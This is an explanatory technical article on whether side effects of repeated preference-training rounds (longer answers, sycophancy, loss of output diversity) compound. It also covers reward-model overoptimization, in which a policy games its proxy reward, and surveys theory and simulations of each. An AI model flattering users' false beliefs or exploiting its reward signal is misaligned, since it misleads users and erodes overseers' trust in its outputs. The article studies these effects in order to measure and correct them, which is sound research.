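# Do the side effects of preference training compound over repeated rounds?

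## What a preference-training round is and what compounding would look like

In preference training, developers push a language model towards answers that raters prefer. The raters can be contractors, users, or another AI model used in their place. Preference training follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate written examples.

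Preference training has well-known side effects. Answers get longer, often without getting better. Models agree with users who are wrong, and their answers to the same prompt become more alike. Developers rarely stop after one round. They collect comparisons of the improved model's answers and train again, sometimes every week. If each round adds to a side effect, a small bias in the ratings could become a large one in the model. The side effect could also stay the same or shrink if raters penalize it in later rounds.

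### One round, step by step

A round is one cycle of sampling answers, labelling them and optimizing the model. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The language model in training, called the policy, writes two or more answers to each prompt, and raters mark the one they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as raters, and they say the model ends up with the preferences of those contractors and of the researchers, not "human values" in general.

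Developers then fit a reward model to the labelled pairs. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r$. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, scores translate into preferences like this:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Raters are expected to pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time when it leads by one point and about 95% of the time when it leads by three.

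Last comes optimization. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, or the anchor for short. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

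The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to the anchor's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the anchor gives two answers equal probability and the reward model scores one of them one point higher. The best policy then favours that answer by 2.7 to 1 if $\beta = 1$, and by about 22,000 to 1 if $\beta = 0.1$.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward also follows from the policy: it equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels in any comparison. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), therefore needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. For each pair, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, it minimizes

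$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training pushes towards preferred answers and away from rejected ones, hardest on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. So a DPO round is: sample, label, optimize on the pairs. Plenty of people skip the sampling too and reuse a published dataset, in which case the pairs often hold answers that some other model wrote.

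Developers can push either method too far. Overoptimization means that the reward-model score keeps rising while raters' real satisfaction stalls or falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this without paying for human labels. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimized policies against them. The gold score rose and then fell. In the reinforcement-learning runs it closely followed the curve $R = d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that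 DPO-type methods also overoptimize, even though they have no separate reward model, and fitted the same curve to them using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

### What a developer can renew between rounds

A second round can change the prompts, labels, reward model, starting policy and anchor, or only some of these.

The fullest version of a round retrains the reward model on new labels for the current policy's answers, producing a refreshed reward model. Bai, Jones and colleagues did this roughly weekly at Anthropic, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policy, mixed the new comparisons with the old, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies against those reward models instead of continuing to train the last policy. Ouyang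 and colleagues say a similar loop is possible, but most of their comparisons came from supervised models that had not yet had any reinforcement learning.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes many variants in between. A developer can fit the new reward model to only the latest comparisons, to all comparisons so far, or to a sample of constant size. The developer can then use the newest reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones. Training can restart the policy from its original checkpoint, continue from the last one, or begin somewhere between the two.

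A loop can also collect new labels in every round from a labeller that doesn't change. Because human raters are expensive, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, trained a preference model on open datasets and used it to label the policy's new answers during training. Any mistake in that model is repeated in every round, so for the question of compounding, this setup is closer to a frozen reward model than to a refreshed one.

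In iterative DPO, the last round's policy typically becomes the next round's anchor, as *TPMM-DPO* (2026) notes. The KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves over all rounds. Researchers also tend to change the anchor and the starting policy together. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on their own outputs and compared DPO runs that continued from the last checkpoint with runs that restarted each time. In both, the anchor was the checkpoint each cycle started from. If a trait grows only in the runs that continue, the cause could be the starting policy, the anchor, or both.

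### The four side effects and how researchers measure them

Length is the easiest side effect to measure. It is the average number of characters or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in a response. Characters are safer for comparing different models, since two models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

Verbosity is length beyond what the question needs. Six hundred words may be right for comparing three pension plans but far too many for naming the capital of Australia. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measures verbosity with 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough (unclear or empty messages, simple facts, one-line coding tasks). Each prompt has a minimal sufficient answer, and a model's score is the number of characters by which its response exceeds that answer, or zero if it doesn't. The researchers,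 most of them at a company called tabularis.ai, settled the minimal answers by internal review, so these are judgement calls, though simple facts leave little room for disagreement. The method doesn't extend to questions that deserve long answers, because there is no minimal answer to compare against and extra length could be padding or substance.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. The usual test is to ask the model a question, ask it again with a user's opinion attached, and count how often the answer changes. The result depends heavily on how the changes are counted. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) includes only multiple-choice questions that the model still answers correctly when the options are swapped, and reports the share of these for which a wrong opinion changes the answer. *Claim Framing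 as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) runs each question with no opinion, with a correct one and with an incorrect one, to distinguish opinions that mislead the model from those that correct it.

That separation is needed because a user's remark may contain real evidence, in which case changing the answer may be rational, as *BASIL* (2025) points out. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore counts how often a model drops a correct answer under pushback that brings no new information separately from how often it fixes a wrong answer once evidence arrives. Even a careful flip rate depends on the kind of pushback. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the ranking of models under an opposing opinion is almost unrelated to their ranking under a bare challenge, so a trend over rounds is meaningful only if every round uses the same test. Flip rates also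 miss flattery, since a model can praise a terrible business plan without changing a single factual answer.

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to one prompt differ from one another. To measure it, a researcher might draw ten answers under the same sampling settings and average the distance between the answers in each of the 45 pairs, based on either shared wording or a numerical representation of meaning. Some papers instead report entropy, the spread of the model's probability over possible outputs. Bai and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning typically reduces entropy a lot. Entropy can be high while the average distance in meaning is low, since a model can vary its wording while repeating one idea. KL divergence can't replace either measure, because a policy can move far from its anchor and still give varied answers. In Roe and colleagues' DPO runs, a measure related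 to entropy at first rose along with the trait they were tracking, and fell only in runs where the text lost coherence.

### Proxy error and rater bias

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and one answer is "Seven minutes" while another is "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one." Raters rightly prefer the longer answer. A reward model fitted to many such pairs may learn that longer is better and give its top score to a 400-word essay on eggs. If raters would reject the essay, this is proxy error, meaning that the reward model's scores don't match the raters' preferences. New labels can correct the error if raters see the essay. The old pairs contain no such essay, which is why it helps to sample answers from the current policy.

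Now suppose the raters are skimming, and they pick the essay because it looks thorough. This is rater bias, which means valuing a trait more than it deserves. New labels from the same raters will contain the same bias, and a more accurate reward model will reproduce it more closely. Removing it requires different raters, different instructions, or an explicit correction for length in the training objective.

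Real data usually contain a mixture. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) examines Anthropic's public dialogue comparisons, in which preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Raters may have been partly right to prefer the longer answers. Models trained on the data with ordinary DPO wrote answers about twice as long, well outside the range of lengths in the dataset. Most of that increase, which happened in a single round, can't be copied from the raters' taste. It looks like extrapolation from a slight preference, so raters could probably catch most of it when labelling new answers.

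Simulations with a gold reward model can show proxy error but not rater bias, because the gold model's scores count as the truth by definition. Gao and colleagues name the part this leaves out, the gap between labels and what people actually want, as the main limitation of their work.

Loss of diversity fits the distinction less well, because it can happen without any mistake. In the two-answer example above, a policy with $\beta = 0.1$ almost never gives the second answer even if the reward model correctly scores it as slightly worse, so better labels would not bring that answer back.

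### Four patterns of growth

A side effect compounds if it grows every round, by at least as much as in the round before. The invented figures below show the average answer length of a model that starts at 200 tokens.

| Pattern | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time rise | 200 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Steady growth | 200 | 240 | 280 | 320 |
| Accelerating growth (20% a round) | 200 | 240 | 288 | 346 |
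| Rise, then reversal | 200 | 240 | 255 | 210 |

Only steady and accelerating growth count as compounding. Measuring the model before and after a single round gives 200 and 240 in every row, so it can't distinguish the patterns. Comparing only the start and end of a longer series helps little, because a rise from 200 to 320 could be three equal steps or one jump in the first round with no change afterward, so researchers also need measurements from the rounds in between.

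Even then, steady and accelerating growth are hard to tell apart early on. After two rounds they differ by 8 tokens. In the dialogue data that Park and colleagues used, the standard deviation of answer length is nearly as large as the mean. If the same held here, the average length of 256 answers, the number Park and colleagues sampled, would have a standard error of about 16 tokens. Using the same prompts in every round would reduce the noise, and running more rounds would help more.

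Thresholds can also make the patterns hard to tell apart. Roe and colleagues say that a trait amplifies if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score is at least 15 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the first trained model's. A score that jumped early by that much and then stayed level would pass this test. Something close to this happened in their DPO runs that restarted every cycle, where the only configuration to pass stopped rising after the second cycle. In the runs that carried on from cycle to cycle, scores could climb until they saturated. Both patterns count as amplification under the paper's rule, but only the climb resembles compounding, and only until the scores saturate.

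### Rounds, stages and versions

Much of the available evidence does not compare rounds. Some of it compares stages, which are the different types of training in one pipeline, such as supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Each stage has its own objective and often its own data. If answers get longer from one stage to the next, the cause may be several different pressures acting once each rather than one pressure acting repeatedly.

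Other evidence compares versions of a chatbot as released to users. Between two versions, a developer may change the underlying model, the training prompts, the instructions to raters, or the hidden text that sets the chatbot's manner. A side effect that grows across versions may thus have little to do with preference training. One that stays level may still be compounding in training, since a developer who notices it may correct it before release. Four unattended rounds on a small model show what happens when nobody intervenes, so they are also weak evidence about commercial models, whose developers do intervene.

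Progress within a round can also be confused with compounding across rounds. Gao and colleagues' curves show the effect of more optimization as a policy moves away from its starting point under one frozen reward model. A graph of answer length against training steps also shows the effect of more optimization. Neither includes the step that matters most for compounding, when raters see the new answers and can object.

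## Theory: what a refreshed reward model can and cannot correct

Gao and colleagues ran only single rounds, but they worked out on paper what their curve, $R = d(a - b\log d)$, implies when raters do get to see the new answers. Suppose a developer covers the same distance $d$ (the square root of the KL divergence) in $k$ equal rounds and refreshes the reward model before each one. Each round covers $d/k$ and adds $\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, so the total is

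$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Refreshing therefore adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score from a single round. For example, with $a = 1$, $b = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, the gold score is about 3.1 with one round and about 7.3 with four. Training longer against a single reward model would not help, since the one-round score peaks at a distance of about 10.3 and falls to zero at 28. With four rounds, the peak is at about 41.

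The result depends on $a$ and $b$ staying the same in every round. For example, the fourth reward model must be as reliable about the fourth policy's answers as the first was about the original policy's. This could fail if better answers are harder to rank, or if the developer divides a fixed labelling budget among too many rounds. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, regardless of model size.

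The formula also assumes that distances add up, so four rounds of 2.5 take the policy 10 away from its start. This is right if every round moves the policy in the same direction. If the directions were unrelated, the policy would end up only about 5 away.

The formula also cannot hold for arbitrarily large $k$. At $d = 10$, using more than ten rounds makes each step shorter than 1, so $\log(d/k)$ is negative and the penalty for overoptimization becomes a bonus. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down below some minimum step length, which they do not specify.

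### The error that new labels leave alone

The $a$ term contributes $a\,d$ regardless of the number of rounds. Gao and colleagues give the two constants different interpretations, which explain why refreshing the reward model helps with only one of them.

They attribute $b$ mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, such as the 400-word essay on boiling an egg. New comparisons of the current policy's answers can correct this kind of error.

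Gao and colleagues connect $a$ with noise. Suppose a reward model's score equals the gold score plus independent noise with a quarter of the gold score's variance. If both are normally distributed, answers that the reward model scores one point above average have gold scores only 0.8 points above average, on average, because part of a high score is noise. A new reward model has new noise, so when a policy is optimized against it, a fifth of the gain in score is again noise. Gao and colleagues expect some errors about length to behave the same way. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may treat length as a sign of informativeness, and the policy can then raise its score by writing longer answers without adding information.

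### How a moving anchor carries bias forward

Whether a side effect accumulates depends on what each round inherits from the one before. The best policy in a round is proportional to the anchor times $e^{r/\beta}$. If the last policy becomes the next anchor, the first round gives $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r_1/\beta}$, the second multiplies this by $e^{r_2/\beta}$, and after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k}{\beta}\right)$$

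We can split each round's reward into three parts, $r_i = q + s + e_i$, where $q$ is the answer's real quality, $s$ is a bias present in every round's reward, such as rater bias, and $e_i$ is an error specific to round $i$. The sum over $k$ rounds is $kq + ks + (e_1 + \dots + e_k)$. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum typically grows as $\sqrt{k}$. After nine rounds, the total bias is nine times that of a single round, while the total error is typically only about three times as large.

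With a frozen reward model, the errors would repeat exactly and enter nine times, just as the bias $s$ does. Refreshing the model prevents this repetition but does not reduce $s$. Quality also enters $k$ times, so the bias doesn't grow relative to it, and the policy becomes both better and more biased over the rounds.

This is more favorable to refreshing than Gao and colleagues' formula, in which noise reduces every step by the same fraction. Their formula assumes that distances add, but independent errors push in different directions, so the distances don't simply add. Real errors are probably between independent and shared. For example, when Bai and colleagues mixed old comparisons with new ones, each reward model shared much of its training data with the previous one.

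With a fixed anchor, by contrast, the target in every round is $\pi_k \propto \pi_0\, e^{r_k/\beta}$, which includes only the latest reward model, so the shared bias enters once. Restarting from the original policy and keeping it as the anchor leads to the same target. In theory it doesn't matter which checkpoint training starts from, but developers usually stop short of the optimum, so a policy that continues from the last round may keep some of its earlier drift. Wolf and colleagues compare restarting with continuing in simulation.

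A developer can also end up with something like a moving anchor without choosing one. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping early. If each round starts from the last checkpoint, uses a weak penalty and stops after a modest change, early stopping is the main limit on how far the policy moves, and that limit resets every round.

### Length: 36 tokens a round

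Suppose the starting policy's answer lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 60. Raters' bias adds 0.0005 to the reward for each token, and $\beta = 0.05$. Multiplying a normal distribution by an exponential shifts its mean by the variance times the slope of the exponent. Here the mean rises by $3600 \times 0.0005 / 0.05 = 36$ tokens, and the standard deviation doesn't change. With a moving anchor, the next round starts from a mean of 236 tokens and adds another 36.

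| Set-up | Shared bias enters | Round-specific errors enter | Mean length after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model, moving anchor | $k$ times | $k$ times | 344 |
| Refreshed reward model, moving anchor | $k$ times | about $\sqrt{k}$ times | 344 |
| Refreshed reward model, fixed anchor | once | once | 236 |

The lengths in the table count only the shared bias.

This bias would be hard to spot in the labels. Given two equally good answers that differ by 100 tokens, raters would pick the longer one 51.2% of the time. A developer would need about 6,400 such comparisons for the result to be two standard errors from an even split. The developer would also see little sign of the problem in the KL divergence if they measured it from each round's own anchor, since it is 0.18 every time. Measured from the original policy, it reaches 2.88 after four rounds.

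The steps are equal because lengths were assumed to follow a normal distribution. Real lengths can't be negative and often have a long right tail, in which case the same bias can add more length each round. With a gamma distribution (a standard skewed curve) that has the same mean and standard deviation, the four rounds give 244, 313, 435 and 714 tokens. Each round makes very long answers more common, so the next round has more of them to favor. I wouldn't read the 714 as a forecast, since a cap on answer length or raters' impatience with long answers would probably limit the growth first.

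### Diversity: from an even split to 95 to 5

Suppose the policy gives two acceptable answers to a prompt equally often, the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher, and $\beta = 0.1$. With a moving anchor, each round multiplies the odds of the higher-scored answer by $e$, about 2.7, so the split goes from 50:50 to 73:27, then 88:12, then 95:5. After three rounds, the chance that two samples differ has fallen from 50% to 9%.

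A gap of 0.1 means that raters prefer the favoured answer 52.5% of the time. The raters may be right, and in that case refreshing the reward model returns the same 0.1 every round. The log-odds then grow by equal steps, which fits the definition of compounding, but the favoured answer's share gains 23 percentage points, then 15, then 7 as it approaches 100%. A researcher will therefore report steady growth if they measure log-odds and slowing growth if they measure the share.

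### When preference training amplifies sycophancy

Length and diversity need only a slope and a gap. For sycophancy, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when one round of training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. They take prompts that convey a false belief and let $A = 1$ if an answer endorses it and $A = 0$ if it doesn't. For the best policy under the KL-penalized objective, the change in the agreement rate is

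$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

with both terms computed over the answers of the policy before training. (Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty used here.) Agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high reward.

An equivalent statement in terms of odds is easier to follow over several rounds. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average among the rest. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. When optimization is weak, this ratio exceeds 1 if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the rest.

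That gap in average reward comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, the gap has the same sign as the average log-odds with which raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Raters can choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons and still give it a lower average reward, if they prefer the correcting answer strongly enough in the rest. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, since that person may share the false belief. This bias is an example of the shared bias $s$ described above, so a refreshed reward model will learn it again.

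The size of the change depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current agreement rate. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its knowledge would hardly change. But over repeated rounds with a moving anchor, a low initial agreement rate only delays the rise. If each round doubles the odds of agreement, a rate of 1% rises to 2%, 4%, 7%, 14% and 24% over five rounds, and the increases keep growing until the rate passes one half.

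The direction can also change while the labels stay the same. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten correcting answers score 0, and the tenth, an unusually good one, scores 3. Agreeing answers then average 1 and correcting answers average 0.3. Starting from a 50% agreement rate with $\beta = 2$ and a moving anchor, the rate goes to 55%, 48%, 31% and 15% over four rounds. The excellent corrections are rare at first, but each round multiplies them faster than any other answers. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample of this type for stronger optimization within one round, and repeated rounds against the same reward have the same effect. Rare, very high-scoring flattery could also reverse an early decline in agreement.

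Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers on these prompts:

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

The penalty holds agreement at its previous level whenever training would have raised it. Of all the policies that meet this condition, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced. Applying the penalty afresh in every round would prevent compounding altogether. But it needs a reliable detector of agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect one may exploit its mistakes. A detector that always misses the same kind of soft endorsement would leave a shared bias in place.

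They tested the mechanism but not the correction. For each factual question, which came with a user's mistaken view, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On about 30–40% of prompts, the answers meant to support the user had the higher average score. The instructions may also have changed the answers' tone or length, so agreement may not explain the whole gap.

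Next they sampled $N$ answers from a separate model and kept the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This was likely because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the result does show that the gap carries over from answers written to instruction to answers a model gives without such instruction.

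If the direction on each prompt stayed the same from round to round, repeated training would push the model towards always agreeing on that 30–40% of prompts and never agreeing on the rest. Average sycophancy would then level off at 30–40%, and a model that started above that would become less sycophantic overall.

### Collapse with accurate rewards

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that KL-penalized training distorts preferences even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. The trained policy's odds between two answers equal the anchor's odds times the odds implied by the reward. If raters split 60:40 between two answers, the anchor splits 80:20, and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy's odds are $4 \times 1.5 = 6$, or 86:14. If each round's trained policy then becomes the next round's anchor, the next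 two rounds give 90:10 and 93:7, even though the raters' preferences stay at 60:40.

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the policy gives almost no weight to a minority preference. The milder distortion is more of a fault on matters of taste or politics than on questions with a correct answer. If 60% of raters recognise the correct dose of a medicine, the model should not give the wrong dose 40% of the time.

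They also checked pairs of sampled answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The anchor often gave one answer nearly all the probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were more even. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because longer texts are less probable simply for containing more tokens, as Xiao and colleagues note, and because a viewpoint can still be expressed in many other ways when one particular wording is improbable.

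Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability, which makes the best policy proportional to $e^{r}$ and independent of the anchor. Applying the bonus to all answers made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish, so they restricted it to answers that are reasonably likely under the anchor. This cut their measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The target depends only on the current reward, so bias within the set of likely answers would not build up over rounds. However, the set could shrink if the anchor that defines it moved.

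Another possible remedy is to replace the usual "reverse" KL penalty with the "forward" form, but *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that this doesn't reliably spread probability over more answers. The idea comes from the forward form's reputation for covering all the answers, while the reverse form is often blamed for concentrating probability on a few. The target distribution depends jointly on the reward, the anchor, and the type and strength of the penalty, and both forms tend to give a concentrated target when the penalty is weak or the rewards are equal. Under the usual penalty, two answers with the same reward keep the ratio the anchor gave them, so a 95:5 split inherited from earlier rounds stays at 95:5 even if raters now value both answers equally.

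*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the reverse KL divergence and suggests using the forward one. This only partly conflicts with the analysis by GX-Chen and colleagues, because the proposal fits the policy directly to a chosen target distribution, whereas they analyse a penalty added to a reward. Their own method also builds a target with several peaks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts.

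*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the anchor gives every answer a nonzero probability, so does the best KL-penalized policy. That probability can still be very small, such as one in 22,000 in the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$. If the anchor is fixed and the rewards stay within bounds, the minimum probability stays the same from round to round, but it can fall towards zero if the anchor moves.

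### Retraining on the outputs people choose

The same accumulation appears without reinforcement learning. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which a model produces $K$ outputs, a user picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. Its motivating example is image generators, where users choose one of four pictures and the chosen pictures end up in later training data.

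When $K$ is very large, each round multiplies the probability of an output by something proportional to $e^r$. Ferbach and colleagues show that $t$ rounds then equal one round of RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$, which matches the moving-anchor formula. When $K$ is smaller, each round changes the distribution less, because it can multiply an output's probability by at most $K$. The average of $e^r$ still rises every round, by at least an amount proportional to the variance of $e^r$, and that variance goes to zero. In the limit, only the outputs with the highest reward remain. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions, so the loop may not end in a single answer.

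They ran ten rounds of this on small photographs in ten categories. When the reward was a classifier's confidence in whatever category it recognised, the category shares grew steadily more uneven, although the reward wasn't designed to favour any category. The classifier never changed, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of refreshing the reward model.

Mixing in data from the original distribution halted the drift. When original data made up two thirds of each round's training set, the categories stayed roughly balanced while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the KL divergence from the original distribution, which applies if curated outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the data. When outputs are compared in pairs ($K = 2$) and one third of the data is curated, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 over any number of rounds.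 The original data limit drift much as a fixed anchor does.

### What would stop the growth

The derivation's weakest point is its assumption that the bias $s$ is the same in every round. Raters who prefer a 240-token answer to a 200-token one may not prefer a 640-token answer to a 600-token one.

Suppose raters like responses of 300 tokens best, and the slope of their preference falls smoothly from the same 0.0005 at 200 tokens to zero at 300. With the other values as before, the mean length goes from 200 to 226, 242, 252 and 259 tokens and never passes 300. Each increase is smaller than the last, so length doesn't compound. But the same labels can add to another side effect, the loss of variety. The standard deviation of length falls from 60 to 38 tokens because the policy converges on the length raters like best.

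If raters lose a preference, a moving anchor preserves the excess it has already produced. In the original length example, if raters stop caring about length after three rounds, the average stays at 308 tokens. Bringing it down requires labels that favour shorter answers, and with a slope of −0.0005, each round of such labels would undo only one earlier round. Under a fixed anchor, the average would return to 200 in the first round after raters became indifferent. A developer could instead subtract a length penalty from the reward, but if the penalty removed only 80% of the bias, about 7 tokens a round would still accumulate.

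Raters may also get used to what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose tastes shift with exposure to a model's outputs. If training uses only outputs that users have selected, an initial advantage grows until one output dominates, and which one depends on the starting point. A large enough share of reference data leads to a single stable outcome instead. If raters of language models adapt in this way, they would come to see longer answers as normal as the answers grew, and they would be slow to penalize the excess length in new labels.

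Sycophancy also becomes harder to correct as it grows more common, because the reward model can learn whether raters prefer agreement or correction only from mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each kind. If the policy agrees 50% of the time, half of all sampled pairs are mixed. At 95% agreement, fewer than one in ten are, and at 99%, only about one in fifty. Raters might be willing to penalize flattery but seldom get the chance. To get more mixed pairs, developers can add answers from earlier policies or ask a model to write a correction, as Shapira and colleagues did to build their test pairs.

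## Simulated RLHF with a reward model retrained every round

Theory does not determine how much of a reward model's error is new in each round, or how much damage a policy carries over when training continues from the last checkpoint. Both matter in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, who ran four full rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model in place of human raters. They retrained the reward model every round, which makes their study the most direct controlled test so far.

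### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues used Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters, as the policy. They first fine-tuned it on example answers from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions for simulating RLHF. In each round, the policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on real human preferences, picked the better one. They then trained a new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters on these choices, and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF). Every 300 steps, both reward models scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

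The KL penalty in this set-up does little to prevent overoptimization. Its coefficient is $\beta = 0.0001$, so a policy at a KL divergence of 200 loses only 0.02 points of reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the same gold model in single-round runs and needed $\beta = 0.2$ to keep a policy from overoptimizing a single reward model when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Wolf and colleagues' results therefore show the effect of retraining the reward model each round with almost no KL penalty.

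### The gap between proxy and gold scores

The best configuration pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the supervised model each time. In the first round, the gold score collapsed at high KL and was negative beyond about 200, far from the score that the trained reward model (the proxy) gave. The gap narrowed with every round. By the fourth, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL, whichever comparisons the researchers kept. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained under every design. (Gao and colleagues' formula doesn't cover this case, because it splits one distance among the rounds, whereas each of these rounds covers the full distance from the supervised model again.)

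Part of the improvement could come from having more labels rather than newer ones. With pooling, the reward model learns from 1,000 comparisons in the first round and 4,000 in the fourth, and Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. But the runs that kept only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did far better in the fourth round than in the first, though they had four seeds instead of eight. Labels on the current policy's answers therefore seem to help even when the number of labels stays the same.

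*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a much larger simulation. It trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 comparisons, using a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro as the rater. One method compared only the original model's answers. Another worked in rounds. Each round collected 25,600 comparisons of the latest policy's answers, pooled them with the earlier ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy from the original checkpoints. With the same number of labels, the method with rounds reached a higher win rate against the original model. However, both methods kept whichever checkpoint had the best win rate on a separate set of prompts, which would hide overoptimization late in a round.

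Average scores can also hide a problem. A reward model may be right on average and still be wrong about the answers it scores highest, which are the ones the policy seeks out. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores. They rescaled both sets of scores to mean 0 and variance 1, so that a difference in units doesn't count, and computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For proxy scores $p$ and gold scores $g$,

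$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{avg} k(p,p') + \operatorname{avg} k(g,g') - 2\operatorname{avg} k(p,g)$$

where $k$ is 1 for two equal scores and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the two distributions match, a proxy score is as close to the gold scores, on average, as it is to other proxy scores, and the MMD is near zero.

In every round, the MMD rose again at high KL, once the policy was producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. The rise was steepest in the first round. The retrained reward model's data includes the last policy's answers but not those the coming round will produce, so some mismatch returns each time.

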